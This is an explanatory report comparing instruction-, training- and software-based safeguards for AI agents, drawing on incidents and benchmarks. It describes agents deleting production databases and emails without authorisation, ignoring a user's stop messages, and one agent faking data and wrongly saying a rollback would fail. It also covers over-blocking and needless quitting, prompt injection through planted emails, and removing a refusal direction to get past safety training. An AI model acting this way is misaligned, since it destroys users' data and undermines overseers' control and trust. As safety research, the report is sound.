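# Instructions, Training and Enforced Limits as Safeguards for AI Agents

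## What the three kinds of safeguard are

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. The term isn't settled, but a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives a working definition: a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks on a user's behalf (*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, 2026). Agents already write software, browse the web and sort mail, and some have destroyed data by mistake. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Replit coding agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025 and another agent that erased the production database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backup, in 2026.

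An instruction-based safeguard is text the model reads that tells it not to take a harmful action. With a training-based safeguard, a developer trains the model not to take the action, which puts that disposition into its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A structural safeguard is a limit that software or infrastructure outside the model enforces, whatever the model decides.

### One cycle of an agent

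*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents work in much the same way. A harness, which is ordinary software, builds the model's input and carries out the actions the model proposes. It first assembles a list of text items: the deployer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a few facts about the computer, and the user's request. Each item has a role that indicates how much weight it should have. From most weight to least, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant.

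The model reads the list and produces more text. If that text is a message to the user, the turn ends. Otherwise it is a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command" or "delete this email". The model cannot run anything itself, so the harness runs the call, appends the output to the list as text, and sends the whole list back to the model. A single turn can include hundreds of these calls.

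So a deployer's rule and a line from a stranger's web page both reach the model as text in one list, and only labels and position tell them apart. The list cannot grow forever, because every model has a context window, the most text it can handle at once. When the list gets too long, Codex compacts it by replacing the conversation so far with a shorter substitute.

Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, writes the cycle as a short set of equations. Simplified, and in plainer notation, the part that matters here is:

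$$a = \pi_\theta(o, m), \quad b = \text{check}(a), \quad E' = \text{run}(b, E)$$

The model π, with weights θ, receives an observation *o* and some memory *m*, and proposes an action *a*. A check turns the proposal into an approved action *b*. Running that action changes the environment from *E* to *E′*, and the cycle repeats. An instruction changes *o* or *m*, while training changes θ. A structural safeguard acts after the model has proposed an action, either through the check or by limiting what the tools and the environment permit. Neither the input nor the weights can widen those limits, provided that the agent cannot edit the software that imposes them.

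### One rule for an email agent

In February 2026 Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to". According to her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which removed her instruction from the agent's context. The agent began deleting emails. She messaged it several times from her phone to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

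Yue's rule, to delete nothing without approval, can be given as a one-sentence instruction. It is best placed in the system prompt, the text a deployer puts at the start of the model's input to set its role and rules, rather than in a chat message like Yue's. Codex, for example, sends the deployer's base instructions in a separate field from the conversation, and compaction replaces only the conversation. A rule in that field would have stayed in the model's input even after a long inbox triggered compaction, but it would have worked only if the model followed it.

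As a trained habit, the rule is a tendency to ask before destroying anything. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes training agents to undo their own changes after long sessions while leaving the user's work alone. GPT-5.5 scored 0.90 on OpenAI's test of avoiding accidental destructive actions, compared with 0.86 for its predecessor. Compaction cannot erase the habit, because it is not part of the text being compacted. But the developer trained the habit for all users, and could not have known that this particular user wanted nothing changed.

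The structural version is a credential that does not allow deletion. Google offers programs several levels of access to a Gmail account, called scopes. The read-only scope lets a program view messages and settings. A broader one lets it read, write and send mail, but only the full scope allows immediate, permanent deletion. Google advises developers to request the narrowest scope they need, an example of what security engineers call least privilege.

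Yue's screenshot shows the agent moving messages to the trash. The broader scope still permits this, so that scope would have made the damage recoverable without preventing it. The read-only scope would have prevented it, but is stricter than the rule, because the agent could not have carried out a deletion even with Yue's approval. To enforce the "without approval" part in software, the harness needs an action gate, a check between the proposed tool call and its execution that holds each deletion until a person approves it.

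Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has gates like this. Users write rules that allow a type of action, deny it, or make the software ask first. According to Anthropic's documentation, the Claude Code software enforces these rules, while written instructions only shape what the model tries to do.

### Dependence on compliance

Suppose the email agent tries to delete messages at every opportunity. The instruction in the system prompt no longer protects them. Neither does the trained habit, because an agent that behaves this way no longer has it. The read-only credential protects them exactly as much as before. A safeguard's dependence on compliance is how much protection it loses if the model stops cooperating with it, and one might rank the three kinds by this measure.

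A model that "stops cooperating" is not necessarily rebelling. By Yue's account, her agent had lost a sentence of its instructions. A model can also misread a rule, follow someone else's instruction, or decide that an exception applies.

A safeguard can have low dependence without being strong. A structural safeguard stops what it covers, but that is often less than people think. Claude Code's rules for blocking shell commands match the command's text, and Anthropic warns that such a rule catches the usual form of a command and "isn't a security boundary around the program". For such a boundary, Anthropic points users to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. Sandboxes don't cover everything either. Bolin notes that the one in Codex covers its built-in shell tool, while tools that users connect from elsewhere must enforce their own limits.

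### Mixed cases

Many safeguards combine these kinds. For example, OpenAI trains its models to follow a confirmation policy, which lists the actions that need the user's approval, and supplies the policy in the system message. OpenAI says this lets it update the policy quickly and lets developers substitute their own. The safeguard depends on both the training and the instruction, so it fails if either one fails.

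Codex combines a structural limit with an instruction. Its harness enforces the sandbox and also inserts a message that describes the sandbox to the model. The message helps the agent avoid trying some actions that the sandbox would block, but the harness would enforce the sandbox even without the message.

The hardest safeguard to classify is a second model that judges the first model's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate classifier reviews actions before they run, and the harness blocks those it rejects. The classifier resembles an enforced limit because it sits outside the agent, but its verdicts come from training. It depends little on the agent's compliance and heavily on its own accuracy, and Anthropic states that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". The Frontier Model Forum instead divides controls into deterministic ones, such as sandboxes, and probabilistic ones, such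 as classifiers. A judge model is probabilistic even though it is outside the agent, so this division does not match the one between instructions, training and enforced limits.

### Three situations that test a safeguard

*SEAM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, divides earlier benchmarks by the source of the trouble: misuse, injection, and harm under benign instructions. This division is useful because a safeguard can work well in one of these situations and poorly in another.

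In misuse, the user wants the harm. An employee might ask the email agent to destroy evidence of a fraud. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, distinguishes misuse from hijacking because a misused agent has understood its instructions perfectly, and what matters is whether it refuses. Restricting the agent's credentials helps only if somebody other than the user controls them. An employer can withhold the power to delete from an employee's agent, but people running agents on their own private accounts can grant them any power they like.

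In prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material the agent reads. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email from an unknown sender with hidden instructions to gather sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. The outsider has no access to the system prompt, the weights or the credentials, and can influence the model only through the message it reads. (The Forum also uses "direct" prompt injection for a user who tries to override the deployer's rules, but here the term covers only outsiders.) The broader Gmail scope prevents permanent deletion but not this attack, because it still lets the agent read and send mail. The read-only scope would block the forwarding because it doesn't let the agent send mail.

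An agent overreaches when it takes an action the user did not authorise while carrying out a legitimate task. Yue's inbox is an example, and no attacker was involved. Qu and colleagues define overreach precisely enough for a program to apply the definition. An action counts if the prompt neither explicitly nor implicitly authorised it and it either changes something or reads from a listed sensitive location. An agent that considers a forbidden step but does not take it has not overreached.

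An AI agent can overreach by reading information as well as by doing things. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, of which 11 served the day's goals and 7 went beyond them. In one of the seven, the assistant phoned the airport without being asked. In another, it looked at the user's bank activity to help with a trip budget, which many people would mind more than the call.

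### What the rates measure

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of threat episodes, in which the agent carries out the forbidden action. The choice of unit makes a large difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an estimate by the security firm Gray Swan that planted instructions succeed against the model in 8.5% of scenarios when the attacker has 15 tries at each, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every try had the same independent chance *p* of success, then 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁵ = 0.085 and *p* would be about 0.6%. Real attempts are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed, but the same model can still look nearly immune when measured per attempt and fairly vulnerable when measured per scenario.

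The overreach rate is the share of runs in which the agent oversteps at least once. Task completion is the share in which it does the job. *SNARE* (2026), another test of coding agents, scores each run separately for overreach and task completion, because an agent can do the job and still overstep. In one run, the agent wrote the database file it had been asked for but included a production database address taken from a file outside its task.

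An agent that does nothing never oversteps, so a low overreach rate means little without the task completion rate. Safeguards can also over-block, which means refusing or stopping permitted actions. The read-only credential, for example, blocks every deletion Yue would have approved. However, safer agents do not always complete fewer tasks. Among the four coding agents that Qu and colleagues compared, OpenHands had the lowest overreach rates and also the highest task completion rate, 74.8% against 69.9% for Claude Code, although the researchers left out OpenHands runs that timed out.

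None of these figures is a forecast of ordinary use. Qu and colleagues admitted a scenario to their benchmark only if a scripted reckless agent set off traps that a scripted cautious one avoided. This helps distinguish between agents but excludes the many everyday tasks that contain no traps. Small changes in the set-up also affect the results. On 76 paired scenarios, Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 overreached in 0.0% of runs when the prompt spelled out the scope of consent and in 17.1% when it did not. In a larger set that varied other features as well, the difference was only 2.6 percentage points. The model Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 1.1% of runs inside OpenHands, which asks before continuing, and in 27.7% inside Claude Code with the permission gate disabled.

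OpenAI has published figures for the same two models on deliberately difficult office tasks and on ordinary work:

| Test, as reported by OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial workplace tasks, no confirmation policy: misaligned outcomes | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Adversarial workplace tasks, with confirmation policy: misaligned outcomes | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| 54,218 ordinary internal coding tasks, replayed: serious flags | 0.135% | 0.063% |

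For the last row, OpenAI took past tasks from its own staff, had each model redo the final turn with simulated tools, and had a monitor flag behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times, or about once in 1,600 tasks. The tasks and the definition of harm differ between the rows, so the gap of fifty times or more is only a rough comparison. The rate also depends on how serious misbehaviour must be to count, since flags for milder misbehaviour, such as overstating success, appeared on 13.62% of Astra's tasks.

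Chat allows a cleaner comparison, because OpenAI measured the same model against the same policy in two ways. GPT-5.5 broke the harassment policy about 18% of the time in conversations chosen for their difficulty, and in an estimated 0.056% of conversation turns in a sample resembling normal traffic.

The everyday figure also misleads, because an attacker does not draw tasks at random from ordinary traffic. Someone planting instructions looks for a scenario that works and reuses it, so the tempting benchmark is the better guide to that threat. Even then, it is only safe to compare results within a single test. *SEAM* does not compare absolute rates of harmful action across benchmarks, because each one counts different harms.

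## How well agents keep to written instructions

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and a written rule is only one part of its input. The rule can make a forbidden tool call much less likely, but the model can still write the call, and the harness will run it unless another safeguard blocks it. Developers train models to prioritize the system prompt over other text, which makes a model more likely to follow a rule placed there but doesn't guarantee that it will.

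An agent that almost always follows a rule can still break it during a long task. If the agent obeys the rule on 99.9% of tool calls and its failures are independent, the chance of at least one violation in a turn of 300 calls is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. In practice, failures cluster in situations that make the rule hard to follow, so they are not independent.

### How a rule loses its hold

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research and 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their users' instructions, and lists 14 pressures that lead to this. Some come from the instruction itself, and can cause an agent that is trying to comply to misjudge what it is allowed to do. A user may ask for an outcome without saying how far the agent should go, or use a phrase with two sensible readings and mean only one. An instruction from an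 earlier conversation can also seem to apply after the circumstances have changed.

Other pressures lead an agent to give less weight to a rule it has understood correctly. The permitted way of doing a task may take more steps than a forbidden shortcut. The user may set conflicting goals without ranking them. Or someone with no authority over the agent may describe a forbidden step as urgent or considerate, and that message appears in the same list as the rule.

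Agents can also lose track of a rule. When an agent works through a large but ordinary collection of material, it may recall an early detail that set a boundary only vaguely or not at all, although it could go back and reread it. Compaction is a more serious problem because the harness replaces the original text, and the model can't follow a rule that is missing from the text it now receives.

### Three deletions

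Agents had written instructions before each of three widely reported deletions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports, from Lemkin's posts, that the agent wiped a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The project was under a "code and action freeze" at the time, and the agent had been told not to proceed without human approval. SFist (2025) quotes another instruction, to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". In The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), Lemkin also claims he told the agent not to change any code without permission.

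The freeze was in practice only an instruction, because the agent could still run commands against the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible" and announced an automatic separation between development and production databases. The company also began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat.

The agent later wrote that it had "panicked" in response to empty queries, but this is weak evidence about the cause, because a model's explanation of its past behaviour is just more generated text. The same agent had told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself.

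In February 2026, Summer Yue sent OpenClaw a chat message telling it to wait for approval while it worked on her inbox, but compaction removed the message. The OECD entry describes the agent as ignoring a critical safety rule, though by Yue's account the rule was no longer in its context. It is harder to explain why the agent continued after her later messages. In the screenshot that Willison describes, she told it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm while it kept issuing commands to clear out old mail. It is unclear whether the harness passed those messages to the model between commands or held them until the run was over. Either way, the messages did not stop the agent, and Yue had to get to the machine.

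PocketOS runs a management platform for rental businesses. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane (posting as lifeof_jer), reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding tool Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's production database and its volume-level backups. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to Railway, the company's infrastructure provider. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours.

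The agent had safety rules. When Crane asked it to explain itself, it listed the ones it had violated, including a rule against guessing, which suggests that the rules were still in its context and that it acted against them anyway. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises some caution, since part of the story is the chatbot's own report. According to The Verge, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using a token that the company had not realised would allow this. PocketOS eventually got its data back.

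Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, he objected that Railway let one call erase a volume and its backups without confirmation, and that its tokens carried broad permissions. His objections seem fair, because a rule against guessing works only if the model notices that it is guessing, and that is a lot to rely on to protect a company's only copies of its data.

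These stories cannot give a failure rate, because nobody counts the freezes that agents respected. For that, one needs controlled tests.

### Putting the policy in the prompt

The most direct test of a written rule is to run the same requests with and without it. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, did this at AWS AI Labs, part of Amazon's cloud business. They wrote business policies of ten kinds, such as a $500 limit on transfers, a ban on entries dated more than 30 days in the past, and a requirement that users touch only their own records. In their definition, a proposed call *c* with arguments *x*, made when the system is in state *s*, breaks the policy if

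$$\text{tool}(c) \notin T \quad \text{or} \quad \text{res}(c) \not\subseteq R \quad \text{or} \quad \phi(x, s) \text{ is false for some condition } \phi$$

where *T* is the set of permitted tools, res(*c*) is the set of resources the call uses, *R* is the set of permitted resources, and each φ is a condition such as the transfer limit. Every violating case in the test uses a permitted tool. Taking tools away from the agent would therefore not have helped, and the agent had to get the amount, the date or the record right.

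Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the attacker and turned each intended violation into a natural-sounding request, and Claude Sonnet 5 was the agent. The researchers ran the agent's calls in simulated environments that could be reset, checked the results with code, and had a person review the labels. Half of the test episodes were threats, and half were benign requests that the agent should carry out.

They also trained a guard, a separate model that checks each proposed call against the policy before it runs. They started with Qwen3-14B, an open model, and trained it for ten rounds on fresh examples, including violations it had missed and permitted calls it had wrongly blocked. The main test has 1,070 episodes from scenarios in the same groups as the guard's training material. A smaller test has 304 episodes from groups not in that material.

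| Set-up | Violation ran, main test | Violation ran, new groups | Benign request refused or blocked, main test | Benign request refused or blocked, new groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the policy | 98.50% | 99.34% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent with the policy in its prompt | 14.77% | 13.16% | 8.79% | 9.21% |
| Guard before training | 19.63% | 17.11% | 3.55% | 1.97% |
| Guard after training | 8.22% | 7.89% | 7.48% | 5.92% |

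The figure of over 98% mostly reflects how the researchers built the test. They collected calls from an agent that did not know the policy and used the violating ones as threat episodes, so an agent without the policy was almost bound to fail. The second row, for an agent given the policy, is more informative. That agent still carried out a violation in about one threat episode in seven, and it refused about one benign request in eleven. Rewording the policy to make the agent more cautious would probably reduce violations but increase refusals of benign requests.

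The trained guard did better on both counts, but the two were tested differently. The guard judged a fixed set of calls from the agent that had not seen the policy, whereas the agent with the policy could revise its plan, for example by proposing a smaller transfer. A guard can only stop bad calls. The agent may still fail to finish the task when its good calls are let through, and Shang and colleagues did not measure how often it finished.

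Moving the judgement outside the agent is not enough either, because most of the trained guard's advantage came from its training. Before training, the guard let through more violations than the agent that had the policy in its prompt. GPT-6-luna, used as a guard without special training, missed 16.64% of threat episodes in the main test and blocked 15.14% of benign ones. Both rates were worse than the prompted agent's.

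The results also depend on how strict the guard is. It can flag a call for verification without blocking it. When Shang and colleagues rescored the results, counting every such flag as a block, violations fell to about 3% in both tests, but over-blocking rose to 12.52% and 17.76%.

A deployer could also use the prompt and the guard together. If they failed independently, about 1.2% of threat episodes in the main test would get past both. That estimate is optimistic, because both probably fail on the same difficult cases. For a rule as simple as a $500 limit, a few lines of code would be a more obvious choice than either, since code can compare two numbers without error. The guard is meant for policies that exist only as prose.

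The test is also limited because its policies are synthetic, each violation shows up in a single call, and the attacker did not adapt its requests to each system. As with other adversarial tests, the 13–15% figure does not predict results in ordinary use.

### Rules that depend on facts the agent cannot see

An agent can understand a rule and still have no way to apply it. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the folder's three files, "Team Reference Sheet", is a headcount-planning document that only HR and management may see, but neither its name nor the tools' output shows this. The agent shares all three files as the user asked and breaks company policy.

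Wu and Gong wrote 60 risky cases like this and 60 safe ones. In some of the risky cases, the recipient is a lawyer whose engagement has ended. In others, the agent reads a confidential report early in a session and later works it into a summary for an outsider. Wu and Gong ran five models on all the cases and reviewed every transcript by hand.

Without any policy in the prompt, the models committed violations in 286 of 300 risky runs, or 95.3%. Wu and Gong then added the organisation's general rules to the system prompt but still left out the facts needed to apply them, such as which file was for HR only. Violations fell to 122 of 300, or 40.7%. The effect varied greatly by model, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 still committing violations in 25% of risky runs and GPT-5.4 nano in 85%.

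The rules helped even though the agents could not see the facts, probably because they made the agents more cautious in general. Wu and Gong count a risky run as safe if the agent declines or hedges, and an agent that has just read a page of confidentiality rules has more reason to do so. Their figures for the safe cases include violations (5.7% with the policy, about the same as without) but not needless refusals, so they do not show whether this caution made the agents less useful.

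The baseline system prompt also told the agents to be proactive, not to ask unnecessary questions and to "just get things done". Wu and Gong chose this wording because they consider it typical of real deployments, and they acknowledge that it probably raised the violation rates. A company worried about its agents sharing the wrong files could first remove any similar wording from its prompts.

Their own remedy is a checker called Sentinel, which has access to the missing facts. Before an outgoing action runs, Sentinel tries it on a temporary copy of the organisation's records and checks whether the result breaks any of seven rules, such as the rule that internal documents must not reach external recipients. On the transcripts from the runs without a policy, Sentinel would have blocked 267 of 304 violations, with five false alarms.

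Sentinel had complete records, which few companies have. When Wu and Gong randomly deleted half of the people, documents and other entities from those records, the share of violations it caught in a simulation fell from 100% to about 52%. Moving a rule from the prompt into software means it no longer depends on the model's compliance, but a check that lacks the relevant fact will allow the action just as the model did.

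### Limits that nobody wrote down

Most users give an agent a task without a written policy and expect it to know where to stop. Qu and colleagues tested whether coding agents do, using OverEager-Bench, a benchmark with 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs across four agent products and six models. In one scenario, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a directory of five files. Two are rubbish, but another is a backup that looks old and holds the only copy of the production credentials. In the researchers' illustration, three of the four products deleted the backup.

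On the same paired scenarios, removing the statement of scope from Claude Code's prompts raised the overreach rate from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Qu and colleagues treat this mainly as a problem for benchmark designers, because an agent with the boundary in its prompt only needs to match its actions to the text rather than work out what the user would want. For deployers, the result is good news, because writing down the limits prevented most of the overreach on these tasks without changing the model or the software.

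The size of the benefit is uncertain, however. For GLM-4.6, it was much smaller in the larger and more varied set of scenarios. When the researchers repeated the MiniMax test with a different random seed, the rate without the statement was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. Users also have to foresee a boundary before they can write it down. A user who knew that the backup held the only credentials would probably not have kept it next to unwanted files.

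The choice of agent product mattered more than the wording. Across the three models that all four products shared, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overreached in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% for OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. The largest gap between two models in the same product was 15.9 percentage points, while Sonnet 4.6's rate varied by 26.6 points across products.

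OpenHands looked safe in the earlier test but was the worst of the same four products in *SNARE*, a later benchmark from the same group. Its average overreach rate there was 36.16%, and with Sonnet 4.6 it was 42.8%, against 1.1% in the earlier test. *SNARE* also counts any file that the agent adds or deletes without being asked, and it steers its runs towards the kinds of scenario in which that agent has already overreached. The benchmark's overall rate of 19.51% across 10,000 runs therefore measures how often the researchers could provoke overreach. The product again explained more of the variation than the model did (56% against 21%), so that finding looks solid, unlike the ranking of products.

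Zhang and colleagues went beyond coding with AuthorizationBench, a benchmark of 286 tasks in ten areas including travel, finance and healthcare. They took 44 tasks directly from their documented cases and made the rest by changing the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure. For each task, they specified the user's instruction, what would count as finishing, and which actions would go beyond the instruction. They left those actions technically possible and avoided text that would warn the agent against them. The test therefore measures whether an agent can infer its limits, and an agent can fail without disobeying an explicit prohibition.

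The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs across 24 combinations. The agents overreached in 19.2% of the runs. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in OpenAI's agent kit, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3 in the same kit. These rates may be underestimates, because the researchers counted only the actions they had listed in advance.

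Whether an agent completed its task did not show whether it had stayed within bounds. Agents overreached in 19.1% of the 6,327 runs that completed the task, almost exactly the overall rate. They also overreached in runs that failed. In one, a user asked for this quarter's target figure, and Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the home directory outside its workspace, read a private finance file there, and ran out of steps.

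More reasoning did not reliably reduce overreach. The overreach rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Across the 12 pairings of model and harness, the change ranged from a fall of 5.9 points to a rise of 5.6, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The agents seem to have misjudged what the user would accept, and thinking for longer did not correct this. If overreach were mostly due to carelessness, more reasoning should have reduced it.

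The researchers also compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the source of the pressure. Agents overreached in 23.5% of runs under benign pressure, such as a convenient shortcut or an ambiguous request, and in 17.6% under malicious injection. All four models showed the same pattern. The lower rate under injection does not show that attackers are the smaller threat, because the planted texts were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can keep rewriting one until it works. Developers have also put a lot of effort into training models to resist planted instructions. Still, a deployer who tests only for attacks will miss much of the problem.

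The stakes also made little difference. In another 91 pairs, agents overreached in 17.9% of runs when the action would cause direct harm to safety or privacy and in 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Telling the agent to ask or stop

An agent that is unsure of its limits can ask the user. In AuthorizationBench, where the user was always reachable, agents consulted the user before completing the task in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so most often (45.6%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often (8.3%). Agents overreached in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user and 21.6% of those in which they did not. After adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the odds of overreach were 40% lower when the agent had asked.

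They call this only an association. The agents may have asked mainly when the boundary was easy to notice, and those may have been the tasks on which they would have behaved well anyway. The user was also simulated, and it answered every question and refused any proposal on the forbidden list. Real users are sometimes unavailable, change their minds, or approve a request without reading it after they have seen many others.

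Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested an instruction directly, which gives better evidence of cause and effect. They ran 12 models on 144 scenarios in which the request is harmless but leaves out something important. A user might ask the agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery without specifying which Alice Smith. A language model simulated the tools, and another model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

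Each agent worked under three prompts. The baseline prompt did not mention quitting. The second told the agent that it could quit at any time, which raised safety scores by an average of 0.17 points. The third and most explicit prompt told the agent that it must quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. This raised safety by 0.40 points over the baseline and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

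Helpfulness fell little overall, even though the agents quit often. Claude 4 Sonnet abandoned 72% of the tasks under the explicit instruction. Its safety score more than doubled, from 1.01 to 2.22, while its helpfulness barely changed, from 1.05 to 1.03. It had little helpfulness to lose, since the scenarios were built to go wrong and it was already scoring about a third of the maximum. On ordinary work, where most tasks are safe to finish, an agent that quit whenever it could not rule out negative consequences would be much more annoying. Even in this test, GPT-4o's helpfulness fell noticeably, from 1.16 to 0.85.

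The average also covers wide variation between models given the same instruction, from never quitting to quitting on most tasks. Llama 3.1 8B never quit under the explicit instruction, and its safety score fell from 0.45 to 0.41. GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, quit only 12% of the time, but its score rose from 1.78 to 2.11. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact gains may not carry over to current ones.

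## Whether trained refusals carry over from chat to tool use

Developers also train models to decline harmful requests even when no rule in the prompt forbids them. This training matters most in misuse, where the person seeking to cause harm may also control the system prompt. But most refusal training has taught models what to write, and an agent can do harm without writing anything objectionable. In 2026 several teams tested whether a model that refuses a request in chat also refuses to make the tool call that would carry it out.

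### What refusal training rewards

The simplest way to train a model to refuse is to show it examples. A developer pairs harmful requests with written refusals and adjusts the weights so that each refusal becomes a more likely reply. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, did this on a small scale with 80 harmful requests. They mixed in 80 ordinary requests with normal answers, because a model trained only on refusals can learn to refuse everything.

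Developers can also let the model write its own answers and have a grader score them against a written standard. The grader may be a person or another model, as in Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic researchers published in 2022. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. In one common form, it looks for weights θ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D(\pi_\theta, \pi_0)$$

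where *x* is the request, *y* is the model's answer and *r* is the score. *D* measures how far the model has moved from its starting version π₀, and β sets the penalty for moving. A good standard gives a high score for refusing to write malware and a low one for refusing to fix an ordinary bug.

A newer approach trains the model to reason about the standard before it answers. In OpenAI's version, called deliberative alignment, the model first learns from examples whose reasoning cites the relevant policy. Further training rewards answers that comply with the policy.

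All of these methods reward only the output that is graded. If every *y* is a written answer, a model that refuses in words gets the same score whether or not it would make the tool call. Developers started with text because chatbots came before agents, and because text is easier to grade than actions, which require simulated tools and a record of what changed.

### One direction for refusal

As a model reads a request, each of its layers represents the text so far as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues published *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which reported that refusal in open chat models depended largely on one direction among these vectors. To find it, one averages the vectors for harmful requests (μ_harm), subtracts the average for harmless ones (μ_benign), and scales the result to length one:

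$$\hat{r} = \frac{\mu_{\text{harm}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harm}} - \mu_{\text{benign}} \rVert}$$

For any vector *x*, the product $\hat{r} \cdot x$ measures the strength of the refusal signal. The models refused much less when the researchers removed the component along $\hat{r}$, leaving $x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\hat{r}$, and refused harmless requests when the researchers added more of it.

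In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) only partly reproduced the result on five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Removing the direction cut Command R 7B's refusals of harmful chat requests from 68% to 33%. The drop was smaller for Mistral 7B (49% to 33%) and Llama 3.1 70B (71% to 59%), and Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 27B refused more often. Adding the direction made Qwen refuse a third of harmless requests and Llama about a quarter. It had almost no effect on Mistral or Gemma, and it turned half of Command R's output into gibberish.

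Some of these failures may come from the choice of layer. A program picked the layer where harmful and harmless requests were furthest apart, which was more than 80% of the way through every model. Arditi and colleagues had also required that removing the direction barely change the model's behaviour on harmless prompts. Only Command R's direction met that requirement at the chosen layer. Qwen and Llama had other layers that would have met it, but Mistral and Gemma had none. Nawal and colleagues also cite research in which models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, or represent refusal along several directions. A single direction therefore describes some models well and others poorly.

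### The same request in chat and with tools

By 2024, researchers had seen signs of a gap between chat and tool use in models that are now long out of date. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reviews that work. In one study, a browser agent running GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours after people reworded the requests, although the model refused the same requests in chat. Another team got past earlier models' safety training in over 90% of attempts by using function calls. *AgentHarm*, which introduced a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, scored refusals and completed harm separately and noted that a refusal could come after several tools had already run.

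In October 2026 Gupta and colleagues measured the gap directly. They wrote 2,304 prompts in matched triples. Each triple presents the same underlying request as plain chat, with tools available, and with tools available plus jailbreak-style pressure. Half of the triples, 384 per model, are harmful. The triples cover finance, healthcare, education and law, and the tools can, for example, place a trade, retrieve a patient's record or change a grade.

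Twenty fixed rules determine whether a tool call is unsafe. One type of rule is triggered when a call requests protected data, and another when an approval field is empty or contains a value that merely asserts a bypass. The rules flagged only 1.4–3.4% of the harmless runs with tools. The main measure is the probability of an unsafe call with tools, given that the model refused the matching request in chat:

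$$\Delta = P(\text{unsafe call with tools} \mid \text{refusal in chat})$$

Because Δ covers only the requests that a model refused in chat, a model cannot get a high score simply by refusing less.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Δ, ordinary wording | Δ, under pressure | Δ, ordinary wording with safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 65.7% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 34.7% | 23% |
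| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 22.9% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 10.7% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 4% |

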